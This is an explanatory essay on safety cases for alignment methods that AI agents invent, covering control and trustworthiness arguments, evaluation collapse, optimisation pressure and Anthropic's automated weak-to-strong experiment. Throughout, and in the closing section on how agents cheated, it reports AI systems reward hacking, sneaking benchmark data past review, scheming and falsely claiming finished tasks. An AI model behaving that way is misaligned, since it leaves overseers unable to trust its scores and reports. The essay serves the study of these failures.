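# Safety cases for alignment methods produced by automated research

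## Safety cases, automated alignment research and the missing template

A safety case is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It has since spread to aviation, defence, cars and healthcare. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have been trying to apply it to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. AI agents have also begun to develop methods for making other AI systems behave as their developers intend. A safety case for a system trained or tested with such a method must include an argument that the method works, and there is no accepted template for that argument.

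*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests such agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent takes one known fault in a model, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training), and looks for further training that reduces it. The agents raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods beat the one-shot ideas of 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The paper also describes a way to cheat, in which a method secretly uses benchmark data but still passes the automated review required before it runs.

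An agent of this kind might give a company a training method that scores well on a deception benchmark. The company then has to decide whether to train its next model with the method, and perhaps whether to let that model work on the company's own code and research. The score is useful evidence, but the method may have removed only the forms of deception that the benchmark contains, and a more capable model may respond to it differently. A safety case is supposed to make these doubts explicit before the company decides.

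### The methods and the loop that produces them

An alignment method changes a model by training or steering it towards what its developers intend. An evaluation method is a way to test, without changing the model, how it behaves or would behave in conditions that nobody wants to create for real. One example is a set of scenarios that tempt a model to lie.

An automated research loop can produce both. In this loop, AI agents propose a method, run the experiment, read the score and try again. Anthropic calls an agent that works this way on an alignment problem an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

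The score always measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for an alignment property nobody can measure directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that direct measurement would require putting an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watching whether it does, which a developer cannot do safely. Developers must instead use honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal activity, and somebody must then judge how much the results reveal about the advanced AI. An agent that raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure is reward hacking.

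Scalable oversight covers ways for people to judge or train AI systems on work they cannot reliably check unaided. Checking gets harder as systems become more capable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a system is better than its human judges, they may be unable to tell whether its answer is good, or even whether its justification for the answer holds up.

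Debate, the technique in that paper's title, is one proposed solution. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, and during training the judge's decision determines which one is rewarded. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, since each system faces an opponent ready to expose its errors.

Sandwiching tests an oversight method while experts can still check the result. Non-experts use the method to supervise a model, and experts then judge how well the non-experts did. The technique gets its name because the model's ability is between that of the two groups.

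### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who can use it and with what safeguards. The objectives must be outcomes, such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk", rather than procedures, such as "the team tested it with the best available techniques". Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that it is safe.

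Their illustration is a large language model that anyone with a free account can use. Arranged as a small tree of claims, it looks roughly like this:

- Top claim: in this deployment, the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
  - Sub-claim: the model could cause such an event only if it crossed one of a listed set of capability red lines. Evidence: a report on possible risks and a consultation of experts.
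  - Sub-claim: the model crosses none of them. Evidence: evaluation results and a report from outside red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the system.
  - Sub-claim: it will stay below them for as long as the case applies. Evidence: a forecast of how much better prompting, added software and further training could make it.

In the stated context, the developers allow for one year of improvement in prompting and software and a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, they have to write a new case.

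The argument that connects each claim to its evidence is easy to leave out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and the argument as the rule that connects them. Feakins and his co-authors, who come from the field of safety assurance, found a published AI example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument. In the tree above, every test result can be correct while the top claim is false, because the experts left a red line off the list. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim could be false even though its evidence is true.

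Small doubts also add up. If a top claim needs four sub-claims, and a reviewer gives each a 90% chance of being true assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 66% chance of holding (0.9⁴). If the argument fails, the system may still be safe, but the developer has not shown that it is. By comparison, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment period as an example threshold.

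Buhl, Sett and their co-authors acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in the industries they come from, despite how widely they have spread. They add that most practitioners believe safety cases work, while critics say they give false assurance.

### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Clymer and his co-authors sort the possible arguments into four groups, which they illustrate with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

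In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team lists the strategies by which the system or its users could do damage, then designs harmless stand-in tasks that anyone able to carry out those strategies could also do. The system has to fail these tasks even after training on human demonstrations of them. The argument is usable today and can be very strong for a weak system, but it stops working as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities on the list.

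In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm if it were free and claims that monitoring, isolation and other restrictions contain it. The developer assumes that some of the models and users are pursuing their best available plan for causing a catastrophe, and has a red team show that such plans fail. The weights, the files that make up the trained model, must be secure, since a thief could run them without the restrictions. As AI systems become more capable, a control argument holds for longer than an inability argument, but it fails when the systems can think of escape plans that the red team would not.

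In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause harm but will not, because it has some stable property such as honesty or obedience to the developer's rules. The developer must show that the property held wherever anyone could reliably check, and that it will continue to hold in deployment. The second is hard to show because a rare input may trigger behaviour that no test sampled. Worse, the system may be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and may behave well only until it has a promising chance to do otherwise. Alignment methods mainly support trustworthiness arguments, because their purpose is to give a system such a property.

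In a deference argument, AI advisers assert that another system is safe, and the developer shows that these advisers are at least as reliable as human decision-makers and give their honest judgement. The developer therefore first needs a trustworthiness argument about the advisers. A company that accepts an agent's assessment of a training method the agent has just invented is already relying on deference, even if no one has justified that reliance.

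Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the groups in this order as systems become more powerful. They rated sixteen concrete arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three.

### What has been published

Published work also becomes scarcer from inability arguments to control, trustworthiness and deference. According to the debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues, by May 2025 Goemans and others had written a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks, Korbak and others had sketched a control case, and Balesni and others had touched on trustworthiness in a paper on scheming. The debate paper was the first detailed sketch for alignment, and the first of any kind to rest mainly on theory about training instead of test results. It lists no work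 on deference.

A template is a reusable argument structure whose claims are already worked out, so users only need to add evidence. A sketch is one hypothetical case, written in detail so that people can look for flaws in it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose sketches when it started its programme in 2024. It accepted that researchers would have to guess many details and that the results would apply less widely than templates. It also said that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the time.

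The debate paper still seems to be the only detailed alignment sketch as of 2026. Later work is either broader or less detailed on this point. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply inability, control and trustworthiness arguments to an AI that tries to manipulate the staff of the company running it. They develop the first two in detail but only briefly outline a few approaches to trustworthiness, and they call current methods of providing evidence for it "largely insufficient". For instance, a model that behaves well when a test tempts it to misbehave may have detected the test.

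Lee and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the field "still lacks a coherent, reusable structure". They offer a library of templates and reusable patterns, sorted by types of claim, argument and evidence. The library helps authors structure an argument, for example that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, or that a case still holds after an update. Their worked example is an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Someone trying to show that a new training method prevents deception in a more capable model would still have to supply the substance of nearly every claim.

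Feakins and colleagues present a case study that covers deceptive alignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities. The top-level goal of their argument is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it with measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. They present this as a basic argument and a foundation for later work.

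### What "no template" means

Safety cases for alignment methods lack agreed claims as well as evidence, so a company does not know which experiments to run.

Nuclear power has agreed standards for showing that a reactor design is safe. *toward safety case inspired basic research*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the American rules. Engineers must show that a new design's theoretical frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. An official guide, based on nuclear physics, sets out which analytical techniques, assumptions and approximations they may use and how they must document each step. AI has no such guide and no comparable science to base one on, and the essay calls robust safety cases for sufficiently advanced AI "hypothetical objects".

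Feakins and colleagues note that the choice of top-level goal for an AI safety case is still an open problem, as is the choice of notation. It is also unclear what counts as a hazard. They ask whether a model trained towards a slightly wrong goal is a hazard in itself, or only once it could cost billions of dollars, or only if it is a superintelligent system that schemes. Two developers who answered differently would write different safety case trees for the same model.

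The largest gap is further down, in the step from the proxy to the property. A safety case needs a reason why a good result on this measure, for this method, should lead us to expect good behaviour where nobody can measure it. That reason can depend closely on the method. In the debate sketch, the central claim is that when both debaters are playing close to their best strategies, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Buhl and colleagues expect the sketch's structure to carry over to other debate protocols and to better forms of scalable oversight, and perhaps it will. But a method that filters training data or adjusts a model's internal activity involves no game and no best strategies, so it would need another reason to think that success in training means safety afterwards. An automated research loop may produce several such methods, each needing a different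 reason. Even for debate, which people have studied since 2018, Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong alignment argument is possible yet, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model in training is not avoiding some strategies to keep them hidden.

Feakins and colleagues offer a good argument against making a safety case template a rule. They insist that safety cases are living documents, which engineers begin at the design stage and maintain until they retire the system, and they criticise a proposal by Clymer's group to turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards. In their comparison, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A form that a company fills in the week before release would therefore miss most of what makes a safety case worth having. The argument is much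 weaker against reusable claims, and Feakins and colleagues themselves point to a rich literature on argument patterns in safety-critical industries and want to see more such patterns for language models.

A safety case can be useful before it is complete. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how UK AISI's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into sub-problems that different people can work on in parallel, some with proofs and some with experiments. The team's research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, treats theoretical guarantees as one part of an alignment case, alongside evidence from a model's behaviour and internals.

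### A case for a system and a case for a method

All the definitions above concern a system in a context, but the agent in the opening example delivered a method. A method is not itself deployed, so it does good or harm through the systems that people train with it or approve because of it.

A case for a method therefore needs a more general top claim, such as that the method produces (or detects) a given property in systems of a given kind, up to a given level of capability, and fails at no more than a given rate. A case for a particular system can then use that as one sub-claim and add that the system falls within the range. The debate sketch includes both kinds of claim without separating them. The claim that debaters playing near their best are mostly honest is about the method, while the claims that training got this model to play near its best and that the setting where it is used can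 tolerate some errors are about one system.

A sound method does not help a system that lies outside the range where the method was tested, and a system can turn out safe even though the method behind it was worthless. But a mistake about a method affects more models than a mistake about a single system, because it enters the safety case for every model that the method helped to train. If the method is an evaluation method, the mistake is also harder to notice, because it produces a clean result. The standard trustworthiness argument depends on developers having *reliably* evaluated a model's behaviour, which presupposes a case for the evaluation method. Of the sixteen arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated, the testbed argument is closest to such a case. Someone trains models to have known behaviour, and auditors then try to predict it. If they succeed, that is evidence about the auditors'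 methods, whichever system they examine next.

Bowkis and colleagues use the overall safety assessment, a broader notion than the safety case. It is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming. If that agent will itself do alignment research, they also require an estimate of the chance that people can judge the agent's research well enough to produce a sound assessment of the generation after it.

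## What the case must cover when an AI designs the method

A company whose agents keep delivering new alignment methods could write a separate safety case for each one, or a single case for the research loop that produces them. The single case would argue that the loop's checks would stop a bad method of any kind. In 2024 Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, writing for the UK's AI Safety Institute, argued that a developer who judges AI-written methods by their test results needs a case for the loop. They added that people will have to write this case as carefully as they would for a method they had invented themselves.

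### Who writes the algorithm and who checks it

Irving and his co-authors use "algorithm" broadly, for any procedure that takes in data and puts out a safe and highly capable AI system. They describe three ways of developing one with help from AI:

1. People write the algorithm and AI fills in details. For instance, people design a way of studying a model's internals, and a language model writes the explanation of each neuron. People are confident that the details cannot make the algorithm unsafe.
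2. AI writes the algorithm and people check the results. People may have a rough idea of what sort of scheme would be good, but the AI explores the options. People then look at how the systems trained this way perform in experiments.
3. AI writes the algorithm and people check the reasoning. They read the AI's explanations and mathematics and judge whether its new experiments are valid, in addition to looking at results.

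At a fourth level, people stop checking the AI's work and trust it to know when it is right. This is the deference argument from Clymer and colleagues' list. Irving and his co-authors set it aside because it needs more capable AI than plans for automated alignment usually start with.

According to Transformer's article on automated safety research, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, tools such as coding assistants and auditing agents belong to the first level. Some newer systems have reached the second. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an automated research loop working on an open problem. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* do much the same for known faults in a model.

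### Why checking the results is not enough

In Irving and his co-authors' model, the second level consists of a controller agent, a research environment, and an evaluation algorithm. The controller does research in the environment, where it has some initial models and can generate data, ask human raters for more, and launch training runs. The evaluation algorithm then tests what the controller has made, using experiments whose details the controller can adjust. These could be existing datasets, sandwiching experiments, or honeypots, which are situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving. If the controller delivers a training component, such as a model that scores answers, the evaluation can test the training method instead of one finished model.

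To be as confident in this arrangement as in a good scheme at the first or third level, the developers could study what the controller did and work out why its method should produce safe models. That would be checking the reasoning, which is level three. Otherwise they need a good reason to believe that the controller, the environment, the evaluation and the trained systems are safe as a whole, whatever details the controller fills in. Anyone who has such a reason has in effect written a scheme for building safe AI and left the details to a machine. This is level one, so the second level reduces to the first.

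Alignment experiments measure a proxy for the property of interest, while drug trials can measure what doctors care about directly. If patients in trials got better, doctors will prescribe a drug even when nobody understands its mechanism. The collapse argument therefore seems to matter more the further the proxy is from the property. Good results are nearly enough when the fault is flattery in a chatbot whose answers anyone can read, but they are much weaker evidence when the fault is a hidden objective in a model more capable than its testers.

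Irving et al. do not think the collapse is a reason to avoid automation, which might make progress much faster. They conclude that the whole arrangement needs its own safety case, written before the loop starts. Its claim is that if the arrangement produces an unsafe model or training method, the evaluation step will catch it.

A case like this would be very useful because one argument would cover every method the loop produces, including methods nobody has thought of yet. That breadth also makes the case very hard to make, because the research environment is flexible and the evaluation has to detect the failures of anything the controller could build there.

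Existing automated research loops already show how the claim can fail. The cheat in the August 2026 paper gets past the automated review. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a method whose effect wears off under further training could pass every check.

The claim covers only dangerous products that go undetected. It does not cover harm the controller might do while it works, which would need a control argument, or false alarms, which could also mislead a developer. A controller that searches through enough rewordings of a harmless prompt may find one that makes a mostly aligned model misbehave, even though nobody would ever type it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* includes a similar warning that enough optimisation pressure might make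 any model look misaligned. A developer shown such a prompt has to decide whether it is realistic, which requires understanding how the controller found it.

### What the evaluation step has to withstand

The loop combines two older ideas, so it has the problems of both. One is process supervision, in which people judge the steps an AI takes instead of only the outcome. The other is scalable oversight, which applies whenever the evaluation uses AI systems to help people judge.

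Reviewers may be unable to judge steps that rely on knowledge they lack. This can happen without superintelligence, because language models already recall far more than any person, even before fine-tuning.

A series of safe steps may also produce an unsafe result. For example, a controller might remove confusing examples from a training set, then shorten the prompts, then keep whichever saved version of the model scores best. A reviewer would approve each step, but together they might produce a model that has learned to recognise the test.

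A third problem is that people make systematic errors, which an AI can exploit. Asking several people or rephrasing the question would help with random errors, but a systematic error produces the same wrong answer each time. A related problem is that an AI helper may detect that an argument is flawed without being able to point to the flaw in a way that a person can check.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, developed the point about human error in 2026. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

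Current models cheat, though people can still catch many cases fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that once agents start to write their own alignment metrics, a flaw in a metric would spread to all later research that optimises against it.

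### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the claims, and can also look at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

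In practice people mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably could not invent a story like that. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence. Carlsmith finds it hard to think of a purely output-focused evaluation, but suggests checking the prime factors of a number. Alignment methods have no equivalent to this check, which anyone can do by multiplying (89 × 97 = 8,633), whoever supplied the factors.

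At the second level of automation, people judge the output, which is the behaviour of the trained models. The collapse argument is similar to the problem with Bob's alibi. A good score is convincing only if we know how easily the controller could have got it with a bad method.

The third level is harder to classify because reading the algorithm evaluates two things. The algorithm is the controller's output, so reading it is an output-focused evaluation of the controller's research. But it is also the process that produces the trained model, so reading it is a process-focused evaluation of that model. Checking the reasoning can therefore add evidence that more test results cannot. At the fourth level, nobody checks the AI researchers' work, so nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence about the researchers themselves.

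Ordinary carelessness is reason enough to examine the research process. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports four kinds of failure in AI systems that do research: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. Someone who sees only the winning score can't detect that last failure. A safety case for an automated research loop therefore needs records of all the runs, including the ones the agent discarded.

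Carlsmith suggests two kinds of evidence about the process. Researchers can look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. They can also study how its behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they cannot. For example, if they can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train a model on difficulty one and test it on difficulty two, which gives some evidence about how it will do on difficulty three. This approach fails if the model is scheming and behaves well only where people can grade it. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a check that catches honest mistakes may miss bugs that the employee is trying to hide.

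### Does limited optimisation pressure rescue the metric?

A developer might admit that the evaluation is imperfect but argue that it is good enough for the amount of searching this controller does. Irving and colleagues anticipated this argument and replied that the developer must still explain why that limit on searching is enough, so the arrangement still needs a safety case.

A simple calculation partly supports the developer's argument. Suppose 20% of candidate methods are sound, and the evaluation passes 90% of sound methods and 10% of unsound ones. If the controller draws new ideas at random and keeps the first that passes, that method has about a 69% chance of being sound, however many ideas the controller discarded before it.

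A real controller reads the score and reworks the ideas that fail. Suppose the evaluation stays the same, but the controller gets ten tries at each idea, and each try changes the score without making the idea any sounder. If the tries are independent, an unsound idea now passes about 65% of the time, and the chance that a passing method is sound drops to about 28%. With unlimited tries it drops to 20%, and passing is no longer evidence that a method is sound.

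*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) defines the evaluator as a proxy for true quality, and pressure as how aggressively the part of the system that directs the research searches against that proxy. Two research loops with the same benchmark can therefore deserve different amounts of trust, because the pressure on it can differ. The paper also reviews earlier work which found that the gap between the proxy and true quality widens with pressure, whatever the agent intends.

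How quickly a proxy fails depends on its rare, large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses a model in which a score is the true quality plus an error. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, choosing the methods with the highest scores still finds good ones. As extreme errors become relatively more common, choosing the highest scores stops helping and eventually makes the expected quality worse. A developer would therefore need to know how often the evaluation is wildly wrong. Ordinary testing is bad at revealing this because such errors are rare until something searches for them.

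*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". However little information about the true goal a developer can convey, some proxy leads to better results than the present level if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. A safe amount of optimisation pressure can therefore exist, but a developer with a particular benchmark still has to find out where the limit is.

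Luck also inflates the best score more as the number of attempts grows. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a researcher who makes many attempts and reports only the best, and notes that each attempt takes fewer resources with AI. If a thousand methods are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for ten methods. Running the winner again removes this kind of error, but it doesn't help against a method that exploits a flaw in the benchmark, because the method will exploit the flaw every time.

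A held-out test, which the agent never sees, is a better defence. Carlsmith notes that training on a detector is very different from using it only to validate the result. A loop in which the agent reads its score after every run is somewhere between the two. A held-out test brings the loop closer to validation, as long as the agent isn't repeatedly sent back to try again when its method fails the test.

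So a metric can still be usable under limited pressure, but only for a particular controller with a known number of attempts and a known amount of feedback. Those limits belong in the scope of the safety case. If the company replaces the controller with a more capable model, it has to make the argument again.

### When less automation would do

If developers have a good argument that the loop's evaluation would catch unsafe products, Irving and his co-authors suggest asking whether the same argument supports a simpler scheme. For example, the argument might depend on the controller being able to bring out a model's hidden behaviour and build honeypots that a misaligned model would fall for. In that case, developers may not need an open-ended research agent. People could instead design a fixed procedure in which an attacker model rewrites situations until a second model misbehaves, and use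 it to test systems directly.

Such a scheme would be easier to analyse, because people would have designed more of its structure. It might work with weaker models, which would make it available earlier and reduce the risk that the controller is misaligned. It would also be easier to secure, and possibly cheaper to run.

This will not always work, because finding a good honeypot may take so much tuning and experimental design that only a capable agent with a lot of freedom can do it. Irving and his co-authors said in 2024 that the idea was hard to test, because nobody had a well-developed argument that people could recognise correct automated safety work. The most important part of their proposal is restricting what the controller can do, and a company can start on that without a complete argument. For example, an agent that may only choose training data for one known fault leaves reviewers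 with far fewer possibilities to consider than one that may rewrite the whole training process.

### The case for delegating

The main reason to delegate is a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues describe having far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Carlsmith adds that AI may soon speed up capabilities research, and that humans may not have enough time to do the safety work if it still depends on their slow and scarce labor.

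Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is one of Wen's co-authors, has argued for delegation since 2022. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he proposed having AI generate alignment work so that people could concentrate on evaluating it, which he thinks is much easier. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims that this holds for academic research, including alignment research. He accepts that it doesn't hold for everything, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

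Reviewers may well be able to find good ideas, but a safety case needs them to avoid accepting bad ones, which is harder. Someone who can pick the most promising of a hundred proposals may still be fooled by a bad one.

Leike's more recent argument, in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), depends less on that claim. He writes that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves and only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects that people can read and understand what such a model does, because alignment research is their own field. He thinks progress is already measurable in several areas, with automated auditing for released models and automated red-teaming for control. In other areas, researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until it is "sufficiently hard to hack".

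Leike relies on the third level where people read the research and on the second where they trust a score. His reliance on scores is open to the collapse argument, because a safety case would have to defend the claim that the score is "sufficiently hard to hack". He calls automated auditing the best alignment metric available but very imperfect, and reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, despite much work in 2025. If agents lack judgement about which experiments are worth doing, he suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. A reader replied under the post that research involves small judgement calls throughout, from how to structure code to what to plot, so reviewers cannot isolate and check them separately.

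Carlsmith also supports automating alignment research, and is most optimistic about the parts that people can test by experiment, where science has a good record. He is more worried about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He counts safety cases as at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Safety cases are therefore among the harder things to delegate.

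It should be possible to test whether people can read and understand an AI researcher's work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them, and counting how many faults they find. If they miss fairly simple faults, they can't be expected to find subtle ones. The author now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form, and is no longer seriously working on it. In the closest existing attempt, by Marks and others, several teams examined a model that the researchers had tampered with.

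## Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, April 2026

In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the set-up so that researchers could experiment with supervising superhuman models before such models exist. Burns and colleagues hoped that the strong model would already know a lot about a task from pre-training, its initial training on huge amounts of text, and that the weak model would only need to bring that knowledge out. The risk is that the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes instead.

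Wen and colleagues had AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods. Unlike most alignment problems, the weak-to-strong problem is well suited to an automated research loop because a computer can grade every attempt. The agents found a method with a nearly perfect score, and the researchers then tried another of the agents' methods on one of Anthropic's production models. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much a good score would contribute to a safety case.

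### Nine agents and a scoring server

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code to shared storage. They could not message each other directly, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* notes that forum posts were therefore their only messages.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. The researchers did not prescribe a workflow, because in earlier trials a fixed sequence of steps had led agents to start full training runs before testing their ideas in smaller experiments.

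The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Both are small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The three tasks each had two possible answers: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat task, and the researchers held back the maths and code tasks to test whether the methods worked on other tasks.

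The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server and got back a single score. It could do this as often as it liked. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and others came from different ones.

### What the score measures

The score is the "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which Burns and his co-authors defined:

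PGR = (student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. A negative PGR means the student does worse than the teacher.

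PGR is relative, so it does not measure how often the student is wrong. In this example, a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4% accuracy, so the student would still get about one question in five wrong. A safety case would have to give the error rate as well. It would also have to address work that people cannot check, for which they will not have the correct labels needed to calculate PGR.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison slightly favored the agents, because they could invent new methods while the authors were tuning known ones. This difference matters mainly for deciding whether to use agents for research, since a safety case concerns how well the winning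 method works, regardless of who found it.

The best result from a large search can also be unrepresentative. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real AI research tasks, the best of three runs on one task scored 80.4, while the average was about 31. A company that wants to use a discovered method can ignore the agents' failed ideas, but it needs to know the chosen method's average performance across repeated training runs.

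### How one discovered method works

One of the methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. Each example in the chat task has two replies, and the teacher labels one as better. Many of these labels are wrong. The method estimates how likely each label is to be right and trains the student on the estimates.

1. Before any training, the method asks the student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Three wordings and two orders give six answers. For each, it records the margin, which is how strongly the student leans towards one reply.
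2. It then describes each example by the teacher's confidence, the student's average margin, how much the margin changes with the wording, and whether student and teacher agree.
3. From these features it estimates how often the teacher makes mistakes on examples of that kind. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
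4. It combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
5. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then uses the trained student's answers to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and repeats the cycle once more.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose the student assigns an 80% probability to A being better, but the teacher chose B. On examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability that A is better is (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 70%, so A remains the more likely answer despite the teacher's choice. If the teacher were reliable on such examples, choosing B 95% of the time when B is better and only 5% when A is better, the probability of A would drop to about 17%, making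 B the more likely answer.

The method therefore uses the teacher's labels where they seem reliable and the student's initial predictions elsewhere. This only helps if those initial predictions are somewhat accurate.

### Moving the methods to new tasks and a bigger model

Wen and his co-authors took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and applied them to maths and code. They could tune settings but not add or remove parts of a method. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

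Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The company's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. Neither account includes a production trial of the method that reached a PGR of 0.97.

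The authors attribute this result to margins that were too small in the first step. If the student in the example above had put the chance of A at 52% instead of 80%, the final probability would have been about 38%, compared with 36% if the student had had no opinion. The method would have had little more than the teacher's label to use. The authors suspect that they failed to bring out what Sonnet 4 knew. They had only asked it to answer A or B immediately, and had not tried letting it reason first.

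This explanation is plausible but untested. According to the full headline of The Decoder's *claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". That slightly overstates what one attempt with one method shows, but it is closer to the evidence than any claim that the method works at that scale.

The second method failed on code and EM Posterior failed on Sonnet 4, and in both cases the student's initial answers carried too little information. A safety case could allow the methods to be used only when those answers are informative enough, for example by requiring a minimum margin on the new data. But a large margin only shows that the student is confident, so the safety case would still need evidence that its confident answers tend to be right.

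### How the agents cheated

The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to reward hacking. For instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the answer from how hard the question was. The agents found other ways in:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
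- On code, agents worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of these models tended to be right. They also ran programs against tests of their own, which gave them the answers without any help from the teacher or the student.
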